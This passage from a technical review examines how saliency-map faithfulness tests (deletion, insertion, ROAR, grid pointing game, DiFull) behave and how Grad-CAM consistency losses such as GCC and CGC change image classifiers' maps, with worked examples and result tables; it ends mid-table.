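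The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. The method with the best average score may therefore give a worse map than another method on a given image. The study covered one network and did not include Grad-CAM, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general result.

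Insertion and deletion also disagree with each other on larger images. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, at 0.50, while LRP scored 0.28. On deletion, where lower is better, LRP scored 0.014 and RISE 0.044. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers an explanation. Insertion starts far from the real image, so a spread-out map helps by restoring some useful context early. Deletion starts at the real image and rewards a sharp map that removes the crucial spot at once. The paper showed the same trade-off within a single method by making its maps coarser or finer. It argues for deletion because the early steps test the network on images close to the one being explained.

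More recent work has not settled which test to trust. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

### Retraining after removal

When a network misclassifies a photograph with half its pixels painted gray, the cause may be the missing information or the gray areas themselves, which are unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this unfamiliarity matters. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5 percent when a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original network could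 not use it.

Hooker and colleagues' test, remove and retrain (ROAR), builds on this result. They make a map for every training and test image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean color, and train a new network from scratch on the damaged images. If the new network's accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image could not supply. They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels.

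They first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so even this ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

On ImageNet and two other large datasets, input gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal. Two methods that combine maps from several noisy copies of the image did far better than random removal. One averages the squared map values, and the other takes the variance of the unsquared values. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but it was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019).

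Grad-CAM's good result may be partly due to its smoothness. If a test removes 90 percent of the pixels at random, the rest still form a rough picture of the whole scene, whereas removing one solid region leaves no such trace of what was there. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method on CIFAR-10, and that smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores.

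The more basic difficulty is that ROAR scores a map using newly trained networks rather than the network the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognizes sailing boats only by the sail, although the blue of the sea would have worked just as well. A faithful map highlights the sail. After the researchers remove the sails, the new networks learn to use the sea, accuracy barely falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in a dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant features, but argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network, and that measuring at several levels of removal can reveal redundancy.

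Removing pixels can also add information. If a map covers a giraffe exactly, removing those pixels leaves a gray area in the shape of a giraffe, and a new network can learn to recognize the giraffe from that shape.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Rieger and Hansen estimated that evaluating all the methods in their study with it would take 241 days on eight GPUs.

### Comparing two networks

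These tests were designed to compare several maps of one fixed network. A consistency loss changes the network as well as its maps, so researchers are comparing the areas for two different networks. The areas can differ because the networks differ, even if the maps are equally good.

A network's confidence alone can change the area under the curve. Suppose a second network always gives two thirds of the first network's probability, so its deletion curve starts at 0.6 instead of 0.9 and its area is 0.217 instead of 0.325. The second network's map then scores better on deletion, although the pixels and their order are the same, and worse on insertion, because its whole insertion curve is lower too.

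Tolerance of damaged images has a similar effect. If a network can recognize a dog in a half-erased image, the probability it assigns to "dog" stays high for longer during deletion, which worsens its deletion score. It also recognizes the dog sooner during insertion, which improves its insertion score.

Petsiuk and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For all four methods, including Grad-CAM, insertion scores were better on ResNet50 and deletion scores were better on VGG16. They write that the values are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier, but only its insertion scores were better. It seems unlikely that differences in explanation quality would make every method score better on ResNet50 by one test and on VGG16 by the other. Akter and colleagues found the same split when they compared a network trained with CGC, a consistency loss, with an ordinary one. The CGC network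 had better insertion scores, the ordinary network had better deletion scores, and their IROF scores were even. A more confident or more tolerant network could produce this split without any change in the quality of its maps, but these results don't establish that this happened.

IROF divides by the original probability, which corrects for initial confidence but not for tolerance. The table shows how much tolerance can matter, using Rieger and Hansen's scores for removing segments at random, in an edge detector's order, and in Grad-CAM's order.

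| Network | Random | Edge detector | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 50.1 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 23.4 |
| Inception | 60.3 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 18.4 |
| ResNet101 | 61.0 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 16.8 |
| ResNet50 | 65.5 | 75.6 | 78.5 | 13.0 |
| VGG19 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 86.1 | 17.7 |

Grad-CAM scored 12.6 points higher on VGG19 than on Xception, but random removal, which uses no explanation, scored 18.3 points higher. Rieger and Hansen noticed that less accurate networks had higher IROF scores and took this as a sign that they were easier to interpret. The random-removal scores suggest that these networks' predictions may instead degrade more easily when any part of the image is removed.

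Subtracting the random score puts Xception ahead. But IROF cannot exceed 100, so Grad-CAM had less room to improve on the random score with VGG19. It covered 56 percent of the distance from the random score to 100 with VGG19 and 47 percent with Xception, which puts VGG19 ahead again. It is unclear from the data which correction is right. A paper that compares networks should at least report the random score for each, so that readers can see how large the problem is.

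A more informative check would test both networks with the same maps. Researchers could delete pixels from both networks' inputs in the order given by the ordinary network's maps, then repeat this with the retrained network's maps. If the retrained network's deletion area is larger with both sets of maps, much of the difference comes from how it handles damaged images. If each network's probability falls fastest with its own maps, those maps contain information specific to that network.

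ROAR does not solve this problem because it trains new networks from scratch, so the network trained with the consistency loss is no longer tested. Researchers could apply the loss again during retraining, but they would then be testing the maps on a third network.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test faithfulness without deleting parts of the image if they know which regions are relevant. The grid pointing game, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2021, joins images of different classes into a grid, typically 2 by 2. The explanation method makes a map for one class, such as the goldfish in the top-left cell. The score is calculated as in the energy pointing game, with the correct cell in place of the box. On a 2 by 2 grid, a uniform map scores 0.25 and a map entirely inside the correct cell scores 1. A map doesn't score better by favoring the center of the picture, and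 the other cells contain objects that could mislead a poor method.

The network can still use evidence from the wrong cell. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two breeds of dog. The network had classified each photograph confidently on its own, but in the grid, the second dog's features affected the score for the first dog's breed. A faithful map should put some heat on the second dog, but the grid pointing game counts that heat as an error.

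Rao and colleagues therefore built a version called DiFull, in which each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The score for the top left cell cannot depend on the other three cells, so any heat in them must be wrong. The bottom right cell contains another photograph of the same class as the top left, so the test also detects methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it. DiFull extends the test that used a network with an unseen zone, where Grad-CAM highlighted pixels that could not affect the score.

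In a milder version called DiPart, the whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together and only the classifiers are separate, so a little information can leak across the borders between cells. The results were very similar to those for DiFull.

The experiments used VGG11 and ResNet18, both trained on ImageNet, with 2,000 maps per method in each test. Rao and colleagues computed every method's maps at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. Researchers normally apply Grad-CAM to the last layer and gradient methods to the input, so the usual comparison gives Grad-CAM an easier task, because it has to explain only the part of the network after that layer.

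In the grid pointing game, Grad-CAM did well at the last layer and badly at earlier ones. At the input of VGG11, its median score was below that of a uniform map. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did poorly at the input but about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over these methods therefore came from the layer where it was applied, not from its formula. For ResNet18, gradient times input and Grad-CAM should score nearly the same at the last layer, because multiplying each activation by its gradient and summing over the feature maps gives HiResCAM, which matches Grad-CAM there.

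Smoothing helped the gradient methods too. On VGG11, heavily smoothed Integrated Gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Smoothing also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores across images from 0.34 to as much as 0.80. Smoothing the product of gradient and input helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which recenters activations during training and can flip the signs of individual contributions. When they added it to VGG11, smoothing no longer helped there either.

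The methods ranked differently on DiFull. Gradient methods were almost perfect at every layer, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing. RISE did poorly at all layers, even though it had scored best in every insertion and deletion comparison in its own paper. Its random masks often cover parts of several cells at once, so it assigns importance to irrelevant pixels that are visible at the same time as relevant ones.

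Grad-CAM scored lower on DiFull than in the grid pointing game at the last layer, because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. This is again because Grad-CAM uses one weight for a whole feature map. If a feature map is equally active in both goldfish photographs and blank elsewhere, each photograph gets half the heat, although only the first affects the score. LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, did not have this problem.

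A high score on DiFull shows only that a method puts little heat outside the correct photograph. A method that scattered its heat at random within that photograph would score 1, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge whether a map is right inside it. The plain input gradient scored almost perfectly on DiFull at the input, but its maps in the grid pointing game were so noisy that they barely reflected the grid.

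Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull also depends on the disconnection. Akter and colleagues took their maps from the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, where global average pooling rules out this error.

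## How does a loss make a network's maps consistent?

The tests described so far evaluate maps after training, but a consistency loss uses maps during training. At each step, the software computes maps for a group of images and measures how far they are from a target. It then adjusts the network's weights to bring the maps closer to the target and, as in ordinary training, to improve classification.

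Consistency losses use the network's own map as the target, because nobody knows what the correct map of a photograph looks like. For example, the map of a flipped photograph should be the mirror image of the original photograph's map, whatever that map looks like. Some other losses train on boxes that people draw around objects. However, *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations* (Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2021) points out that a network may need only the head to recognize a dog. *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) notes that for a label such as "age between 18 and 60", people may not even agree on where to look.

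### The squared difference

Guo and colleagues run each image through the network twice, once as it is and once flipped, and make a class activation map (CAM) for every label each time. They flip the first map so that the two line up, subtract one from the other cell by cell, and average the squares. For one image and one label, the loss is

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Big( T(g(x))_{ij} - g(T(x))_{ij} \Big)^2,$$

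where $g(x)$ is the map of image $x$, $T$ is the flip and $Z$ is the number of cells.

Suppose the map for "hat" has a 2 in the top left of a 2 by 2 grid and zeros elsewhere. Flipping it moves the 2 to the top right. If the network's map for the flipped photograph is instead

$$g(T(x)) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the two maps differ by 1 in the top right and by 1 in the bottom right, so the loss is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Training minimizes the classification loss plus this loss multiplied by a weight, λ, which sets how much consistency counts. The same method works for rotation, shifts and changes of scale.

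Ordinary training often includes flipped copies of the images, a practice called data augmentation. Augmentation only teaches the network to give the same answer for both copies, so its maps can still differ. Guo and colleagues compared augmentation with consistency losses on photographs of people with labels such as "hat" and "long sleeves". They scored each network by mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks the images for each label. Augmentation alone gave 84.2 percent. Adding a loss that made the feature maps consistent gave 85.1, and making the final predictions consistent gave 85.4. Making the class activation maps consistent gave the best score, 86.3, though it led by only about one point.

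Lee and Cho (2021), in *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency*, used squared differences between Grad-CAM maps to learn from images without labels. A consistency loss suits this purpose because it can be computed without knowing the correct class. They trained a ResNet-50 on 5,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and between 2,500 and 10,000 unlabeled ones. The total loss had three terms: the ordinary classification loss on the labeled images, a term that rewarded matching predictions for an unlabeled image and its altered copy, and a term that rewarded matching maps.

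Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, so Lee and Cho tried the map term at the end of each of the network's four blocks. With 5,000 unlabeled images, the third block gave the highest accuracy, 90.41 percent, while the first gave 89.33 percent. Without the map term, accuracy was 89.61 percent when training on labeled images alone and 89.64 percent with the first two terms. The third block's gain is under one point, which is smaller than the variation between runs without the map term. Picking the best of four layers after seeing the results also favors the method. Lee and Cho suggest, as a hypothesis for further experiments, that early layers would suit classes that differ in small details, such as leopards and cheetahs.

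### A uniform map satisfies the loss

Guo and colleagues measured their loss on test images before and after adding it to training. It fell from 93.23 to 2.85 under flips and from 64.34 to 0.74 under changes of scale. Part of this drop may come from augmentation, because the network trained without the loss was also trained without flipped or rescaled copies.

The loss also depends on the size of the values in the maps. Halving every value divides the loss by four without moving the hot regions. Smaller values alone could explain the whole drop under flips only if they shrank almost sixfold. That would hurt classification, because in a CAM-type network like this one the class score is the average of the map plus a constant, so the scores would shrink too.

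Flattening the maps harms classification much less. In the "hat" example, the original map averages 0.5. A map with 0.5 in all four cells has the same average, so the network gives "hat" the same score. Flipping this map changes nothing, so if the network also produces 0.5 everywhere for the flipped photograph, the squared difference is zero. The classification loss depends only on the scores, so it doesn't penalize this solution.

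A network can produce a uniform map without using the whole photograph, because a hat in one corner can activate cells across the grid. The map would then be perfectly consistent but would not show where the hat was.

The maps from Guo and colleagues' networks don't seem to have become uniform. Their examples highlight the face for "face mask" and the legs for "jeans". Starting from networks trained on ImageNet may have helped, because those networks had already learned maps with distinct hot regions. But the squared-difference loss itself doesn't prevent the maps from becoming uniform.

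### Composite images

The loss proposed by Pillai and Pirsiavash, which later work calls GCC, penalizes uniform maps by placing other photographs next to the original. For a training image of a keyboard, for example, the software picks three images with other labels, called distractors, and joins all four into a 2 by 2 grid, with the keyboard in a random cell. The grid is twice as wide and twice as tall as the original image, so each photograph keeps its size.

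The software then makes two "keyboard" maps, one for the original photograph and one for the composite, and scales each so that its values add up to 1. The target for the composite is the original map in the keyboard's cell and zeros in the other three, since the distractors should contain no keyboard. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the composite's map and this target:

$$L_{\text{GCC}} = \sum_{i,j} \left| \, \hat{g}(c)_{ij} - \tilde{g}(c)_{ij} \right|,$$

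where $c$ is the composite, $\hat{g}(c)$ its scaled map and $\tilde{g}(c)$ the target. The loss is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if the map and the target share no heat.

If the network produces a uniform map for every image, the target has all its heat in the keyboard's cell, while the composite's map has only a quarter of its heat there. The loss is 0.75 in that cell and 0.25 in each of the other three, or 1.5 in total. Uniform maps therefore no longer satisfy the loss.

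Pillai and Pirsiavash wanted to stop networks from relying on context. If most training images of fish show someone holding the fish, a network may learn to recognize fish by the person's hands. GCC doesn't directly penalize heat on those hands, because the target copies whatever the network's map highlights in the original photograph. But if a distractor shows a harpist and the network's "fish" map highlights the harpist's hands, the loss penalizes that heat. Over many composites, this could make hands less useful as evidence for fish.

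The method relies on the labels to ensure that the distractors don't contain the object. But ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, and a picture labeled "desk" may well include a keyboard. The loss would then penalize the network for correctly responding to the keyboard. GCC also doesn't test whether maps flip when the photograph does, because the photograph keeps its orientation in the composite. It rewards a map that stays the same when the photograph's position and neighbors change.

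For the maps, Pillai and Pirsiavash used the HiResCAM formula, a choice that affected only networks without global average pooling, such as AlexNet.

### Contrasting each map with the others

In *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021) introduced the successor to GCC, a loss called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). It trains the network to make an image's map more similar to the map of its own transformed copy than to the maps of other images in the batch, the group of images that the network processes together in one training step. CGC uses no composites because, the researchers argued, composites are unlike the photographs a network is normally given.

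For each image $x_i$ in a batch of $n$, the software draws a random transformation $T_i$ that combines scaling, cropping and flipping. It makes a Grad-CAM map of the original image and transforms that map, which gives $T_i(g_i(x_i))$. It also transforms the image and makes a second map, $g_i(T_i(x_i))$. These two maps are the positive pair and should match. The first map should differ from the negatives, which are the maps of the other $n - 1$ transformed images, $g_j(T_j(x_j))$.

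Pillai and colleagues compare maps by cosine similarity. This multiplies two maps cell by cell, adds up the products and divides the total by the lengths of both maps, where a map's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Since Grad-CAM has no negative values, the similarity ranges from 0 for maps that share no heat to 1 for maps that are identical apart from their overall intensity. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between the transformed map of image $i$ and the map of transformed image $j$:

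$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{sim}\big( T_i(g_i(x_i)), \; g_j(T_j(x_j)) \big).$$

The loss for image $i$ is then

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

The fraction works like a softmax over the batch. When the positive pair is much more similar than all the negative pairs, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. The temperature, τ, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Suppose two negatives have similarities of 0.9 and 0.4. At τ = 0.5, the value Pillai and colleagues used, the first negative has $e^{(0.9-0.4)/0.5}$, or about 2.7, times the weight of the second in the sum. At τ = 0.1, it would have about 148 times the weight, and training would concentrate almost entirely on the most similar maps.

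Each image takes a turn as $x_i$, and the batch loss is the sum $L_{\text{CGC}} = \sum_i L_i$. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{CGC}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. On ImageNet, Pillai and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for ResNet-18. A larger λ does not always improve the maps. On ResNet-18, the share of heat inside the object's box was 54.47 percent with ordinary training, 66.19 percent at λ = 0.5 and 52.60 percent at λ = 2. They suggest that too high a weight applies the loss to maps that are still noisy.

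Both maps in a positive pair must explain the same class, so CGC uses the network's top prediction for the original image for both. Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a tennis ball. The network's top prediction is "dog", but for a crop that shows mainly the ball, it is "tennis ball". Comparing a dog map with a ball map would penalize the network for a difference that should exist. Using the prediction instead of the label lets CGC train on unlabeled images. But if the network misclassifies the dog as a wolf, the loss makes its maps for "wolf" consistent.

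Cropping causes another problem when it removes the evidence the network relied on. If the network recognizes the dog by its head and the crop cuts the head off, the part of the original map inside the crop contains only low values. Cosine similarity ignores overall intensity, so these low values become the target as if they marked the main evidence. When Akter and colleagues used CGC on brain scans, a random crop could keep as little as 8 percent of the image. They warn that some crops may have excluded clinically relevant anatomy.

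Because cosine similarity ignores intensity, it also stays at 1 if flipping a photograph cuts every value in the map to a quarter. Guo and colleagues' squared-difference loss would penalize this change because it compares the values themselves. It also compares negative values, since their maps have no ReLU. Grad-CAM's ReLU removes negative values, so a loss based on Grad-CAM doesn't penalize shifts in the evidence against the class unless they change the positive part of the map.

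### What the loss value means

Pillai and colleagues also report the CGC loss on test images, using batches of 32. Working out a few cases shows what the number can and can't reveal. Suppose that the positive pair has similarity $p$ and that each of the 31 negatives has similarity $q$. With τ = 0.5, the loss for one image is

$$L_i = \ln\left( 1 + 31 \, e^{2(q - p)} \right).$$

If every image has the same map, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, and the loss is ln 32, or 3.47. This includes the case where every map is uniform, so the consistency of uniform maps doesn't reduce the CGC loss. If the positive pair's maps match perfectly and no negative map has heat in the same places, $p$ is 1, $q$ is 0, and the loss is 1.65, the lowest possible value for a batch of 32.

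| Similarity to own transformed copy ($p$) | Similarity to each other image ($q$) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.52 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.65 |

The loss in this simplified case depends only on the gap between $p$ and $q$, so it mixes two properties: how well a map follows its own image and how much it differs from the maps of other images. From the second row of the table to the third, the similarity to the image's own copy drops from 0.9 to 0.8, so the maps have become less consistent. The loss still falls from 3.08 to 2.52 because the maps of different images have become less similar. Akter and colleagues recommend measuring transformation consistency directly, and with CGC that means reporting the average of $p$ separately.

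Loss values from different batch sizes aren't comparable either. With 256 images, the size Pillai and colleagues used for training, identical maps give a loss of 5.55, and the lowest value the formula allows is 3.57. A real network could hardly reach that minimum, because the last layer of a ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid for a standard image, so at most 49 maps can avoid overlapping.

Some overlap between different images' maps is also correct. If two photographs show a horse in the middle, faithful maps for both may highlight the middle, but the loss pushes the maps apart, even when the images belong to the same class. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, few of an image's negatives in a batch share its class. In Akter and colleagues' study, which had three tumor types and batches of 16, most images would have had several such negatives.

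### Training without the negatives

Pillai and colleagues tested what the negatives contribute by training networks without them. They replaced the contrastive loss with the squared difference between the two maps of the positive pair, after normalizing both. For maps $a$ and $b$ of length 1, this equals

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(a, b),$$

so the simpler loss still rewards the same kind of match between an image and its transformed copy.

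With this loss, ResNet-50's maps had an average of 39.84 percent of their heat inside the object's box on ImageNet, compared with 54.77 percent with ordinary training and 71.75 percent with the full CGC loss. In the examples that Pillai and colleagues show, the maps of the network trained without negatives spread almost evenly across the image, as one would expect if it had found the uniform solution. The result for ResNet-18 was similar, at 44.08 percent.

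Rewarding consistency alone therefore made localization worse than using no consistency loss, and CGC's improvement in localization depends on the negatives. Without a network trained only to make different images' maps differ, we can't tell how much the positive pairs contributed.

The negatives may improve the score partly by making the hot regions smaller. If two maps each highlight a random half of the cells, their cosine similarity is about 0.5. If each highlights a random tenth, it is about 0.1. A network can therefore reduce the overlap between maps of different images by shrinking their hot regions, and smaller regions fit more easily inside a box. Pillai and colleagues consider smaller regions desirable because they want the map to mark only the most distinctive part of an object. In one example, the CGC network's map for a red-headed woodpecker highlights the head, whereas the ordinary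 network's map covers the whole bird. But a map with a smaller hot region is not necessarily more faithful, since the ordinary network might have used the whole bird.

### Gradients of gradients

Training a network on its Grad-CAM maps requires an extra step of differentiation. Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The consistency loss depends on the maps, and each map depends on the gradient of the class score, so the software must calculate how that gradient would change with each weight (a gradient of a gradient).

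Suppose the last layer has one cell with activation $A = 3$, and the rest of the network computes the score $y = wA^2$ with $w = 0.5$. The gradient of the score with respect to $A$ is $2wA = 3$, so the Grad-CAM value of the cell is 3 × 3 = 9. If $w$ rises to 0.51, the gradient becomes 3.06 and the Grad-CAM value becomes 9.18. Software that treated the gradient as a fixed number would calculate that $w$ had no influence on the map.

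Common software such as PyTorch can differentiate a gradient because it can record the gradient's calculation as a series of operations. However, it has to keep that record in memory until the second differentiation is done. CGC also needs two maps for every image. Training a ResNet-50 on two graphics processors took Pillai and colleagues about 100 hours with CGC and about 70 hours without it. Only training needs the extra memory and time, so classifying an image takes no longer with a network trained this way.

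At the last layer of a ResNet, software may be able to skip the second differentiation by reading the trained weights directly, as Guo and colleagues do with CAM. It would still have to process each image twice.

### Two ways for the loss to fall

Pillai and Pirsiavash write that maps can be inconsistent because the saliency method describes the network wrongly or because the network relies on something it shouldn't. They assume that the method is right and try to correct the network. Pillai and colleagues also assume that Grad-CAM is accurate, although they acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that it can be unreliable. The loss only compares maps, so it can fall even if the network still uses the same evidence.

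The network in the earlier example recognizes a bus by its route number in ordinary photographs and by its wheels in mirrored ones. Training with a consistency loss might teach it to use the wheels in both. Its maps would then match because it was using the same evidence, which is what the researchers want.

But the network might also keep using the number in one version and the wheels in the other, while the activations that Grad-CAM reads end up in the same place. A cell over the windshield, for example, can respond to both the number above it and the wheels below it. Both maps would then highlight the windshield and the loss would fall, even though the network still relied on different parts of the two versions. Covering the wheels in each version would reveal this difference.

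The second possibility is realistic, because researchers have trained networks to produce different maps while barely changing their predictions. The ablation without negatives also shows that maps and accuracy are only loosely connected. The two ResNet-50 networks had 71.75 and 39.84 percent of their heat in the box, but their accuracies were 74.60 and 74.80 percent. They may have relied on different evidence to reach nearly the same accuracy, but it is hard to believe that the second network used all parts of each image about equally.

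A saliency method that the loss didn't use offers a partial check, because it should also show whether the network has come to rely much more on the object. With the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, CGC raised the share of heat in the box only from 74.78 to 75.50 percent. This small gain could mean that the ordinary network already relied mostly on the object, leaving little to improve, or that CGC mainly changed the quantities Grad-CAM uses.

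Even when the evidence a network uses becomes steadier, it may be the wrong evidence. If a network identifies horses by a photo agency's logo, its maps already flip when the image does, so the positive pairs don't discourage this shortcut. Consistency losses can discourage a shortcut only if it makes the maps inconsistent or, in GCC and CGC, if it produces heat that the loss penalizes using the comparison images.

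Jiao and colleagues make a related criticism of GCC and CGC, arguing that a network can produce consistent Grad-CAM maps while its predictions remain sensitive to flips and rotations. Their loss replaces the Grad-CAM map with regions found by testing how parts of the image affect the output, which ties the training target more closely to what the network uses.

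## What did consistency training achieve in its authors' experiments?

On ImageNet, GCC and CGC both moved Grad-CAM heat from the background into the object's box, and both lowered classification accuracy. CGC changed the maps much more than GCC did. It is harder to tell whether the networks came to rely on different evidence, because most of the scores in the two papers come from Grad-CAM maps, which the losses trained the networks to change.

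### Composite images

Pillai and Pirsiavash trained three architectures on ImageNet with GCC and compared them with ordinary networks. They scored the maps by the pointing game, with a margin of 15 pixels, and by the share of heat inside the object's box. They also placed test images in composites with three distractors and measured the share of heat on the distractors, where lower is better and a uniform map would score 75 percent. In the two ResNets, they tried replacing global average pooling with global max pooling, which passes on each feature map's highest activation instead of its average. All scores below are percentages.

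| Network | Training | Accuracy | Pointing game | Heat in box | Heat on distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.51 | 72.8 | 45.78 | 43.53 |
| AlexNet | GCC | 56.16 | 73.7 | 48.10 | 33.94 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 69.43 | 79.8 | 54.36 | 24.35 |
| ResNet-18 | GCC | 67.74 | 80.0 | 57.73 | 7.62 |
| ResNet-18 | Max pooling | 69.08 | 79.3 | 62.89 | 38.96 |
| ResNet-18 | Max pooling and GCC | 69.02 | 79.6 | 65.35 | 31.15 |
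| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.13 | 80.0 | 54.78 | 21.48 |
| ResNet-50 | GCC | 74.40 | 80.3 | 59.42 | 7.43 |
| ResNet-50 | Max pooling | 74.63 | 79.8 | 54.23 | 33.91 |
| ResNet-50 | Max pooling and GCC | 74.14 | 79.6 | 59.70 | 21.30 |

GCC's clearest success was cutting ResNet-50's heat on the distractors by about two thirds. The loss penalizes this heat directly, so the result mainly shows that the training worked on new images. The 4.64-point rise in heat inside the box is more interesting because the loss never used boxes.

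The pointing game score hardly changed. The hottest point already fell in or near the box four times out of five, so most of the change was in the weaker heat elsewhere on the map. Pillai and Pirsiavash also drew 100 random points from each map, with hotter places more likely to be chosen, and measured the share that landed in the box or its margin. On ResNet-50, that share rose from 60.95 to 65.26 percent.

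On ResNet-18, switching to max pooling put more heat in the box than GCC did and reduced accuracy less. With max pooling, only the peak of each feature map affects the score, and the paper's HiResCAM formula gives heat only to that peak, so the maps become sharper. But max pooling also increased the heat on the distractors, and on ResNet-50 it did not increase the heat in the box.

The AlexNet results suggest that the gains may depend on the formula used in training. The loss used HiResCAM, which gives different maps from Grad-CAM on AlexNet. The share of heat inside the box rose by 8.4 points, from 46.79 to 55.20 percent, when measured with HiResCAM, but by only 2.3 points when measured with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's averaging may have hidden part of a real improvement, so this difference doesn't prove that the gain was specific to HiResCAM.

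### CGC on ImageNet and on unusual scenes

Pillai and colleagues reported larger gains for CGC. They also tested it on 100 ImageNet classes and on UnRel, a set of photographs showing objects in unusual situations, such as a person riding a giraffe. For UnRel, they tested the ImageNet-trained networks on the 28 categories that the two datasets share.

| Test images | Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CGC | Heat in box, ordinary | Heat in box, CGC |
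|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 74.60 | 54.77 | 71.75 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 66.37 | 54.47 | 65.83 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ResNet-50 | 86.40 | 84.04 | 53.60 | 72.32 |
| UnRel | ResNet-50 | 40.66 | 38.25 | 51.66 | 74.20 |

On ResNet-50, CGC put 12 percentage points more of the heat in the box than GCC did, at about the same accuracy. But on ResNet-18, the earlier combination of GCC and max pooling had put 65.35 percent of the heat in the box, almost the same as CGC, and its accuracy was higher, at 69.02 percent compared with 66.37 percent for CGC. The CGC paper compares CGC with GCC but not with the max-pooling variants.

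The code that Pillai and colleagues released enlarges test images to 448 pixels before scoring the heat in the box. At that size, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has a 14 by 14 grid instead of the usual 7 by 7. The code does this for both networks, but their absolute scores might differ at the image size used in training.

Two other scores for ResNet-50 also improved. The CGC loss on test images fell from 3.15 to 2.64, compared with 3.09 for GCC. If every image had the same similarities, the gap between a map's similarity to its own transformed copy and its similarity to other images' maps would have grown from about 0.16 to 0.43. Pillai and colleagues don't report the two similarities separately, so it is unclear how much of the change was in consistency. The insertion score rose from 0.486 to 0.522, but insertion also favors a network that handles incomplete images better. Deletion tends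 to penalize such a network, so it would have been a useful second measure, but the paper doesn't include it.

The accuracy figures for UnRel, where objects appear in strange surroundings, give no sign that CGC made the network less dependent on context. With CGC, accuracy fell by 2.41 points on UnRel and 1.53 on ImageNet, even though the network's heat in the box rose by 22.5 points on UnRel. If CGC had taught the network to rely on objects instead of their usual surroundings, it should have had an advantage on UnRel, or at least have lost less accuracy there than on ImageNet. This evidence is indirect, and other differences between the image collections could have hidden a small benefit.

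### Birds, cars and small training sets

CGC did better in fine-grained classification, where a network has to distinguish similar things such as species of bird or models of car. Pillai and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and continued training them on four smaller datasets, with three runs for each method. Accuracy rose by 2.07 points for aircraft, far more than the variation between runs. It also rose by 1.40 points for the CUB birds, 0.57 for cars and 0.09 for flowers, though the gain for flowers is smaller than the ordinary network's standard deviation of 0.23.

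They then repeated the experiment with only 1, 5 or 10 training images per class, averaging accuracy over 20 random selections. The table covers only the bird and car datasets because the others have no boxes.

| Dataset | Images per class | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CGC | Heat in box, ordinary | Heat in box, CGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
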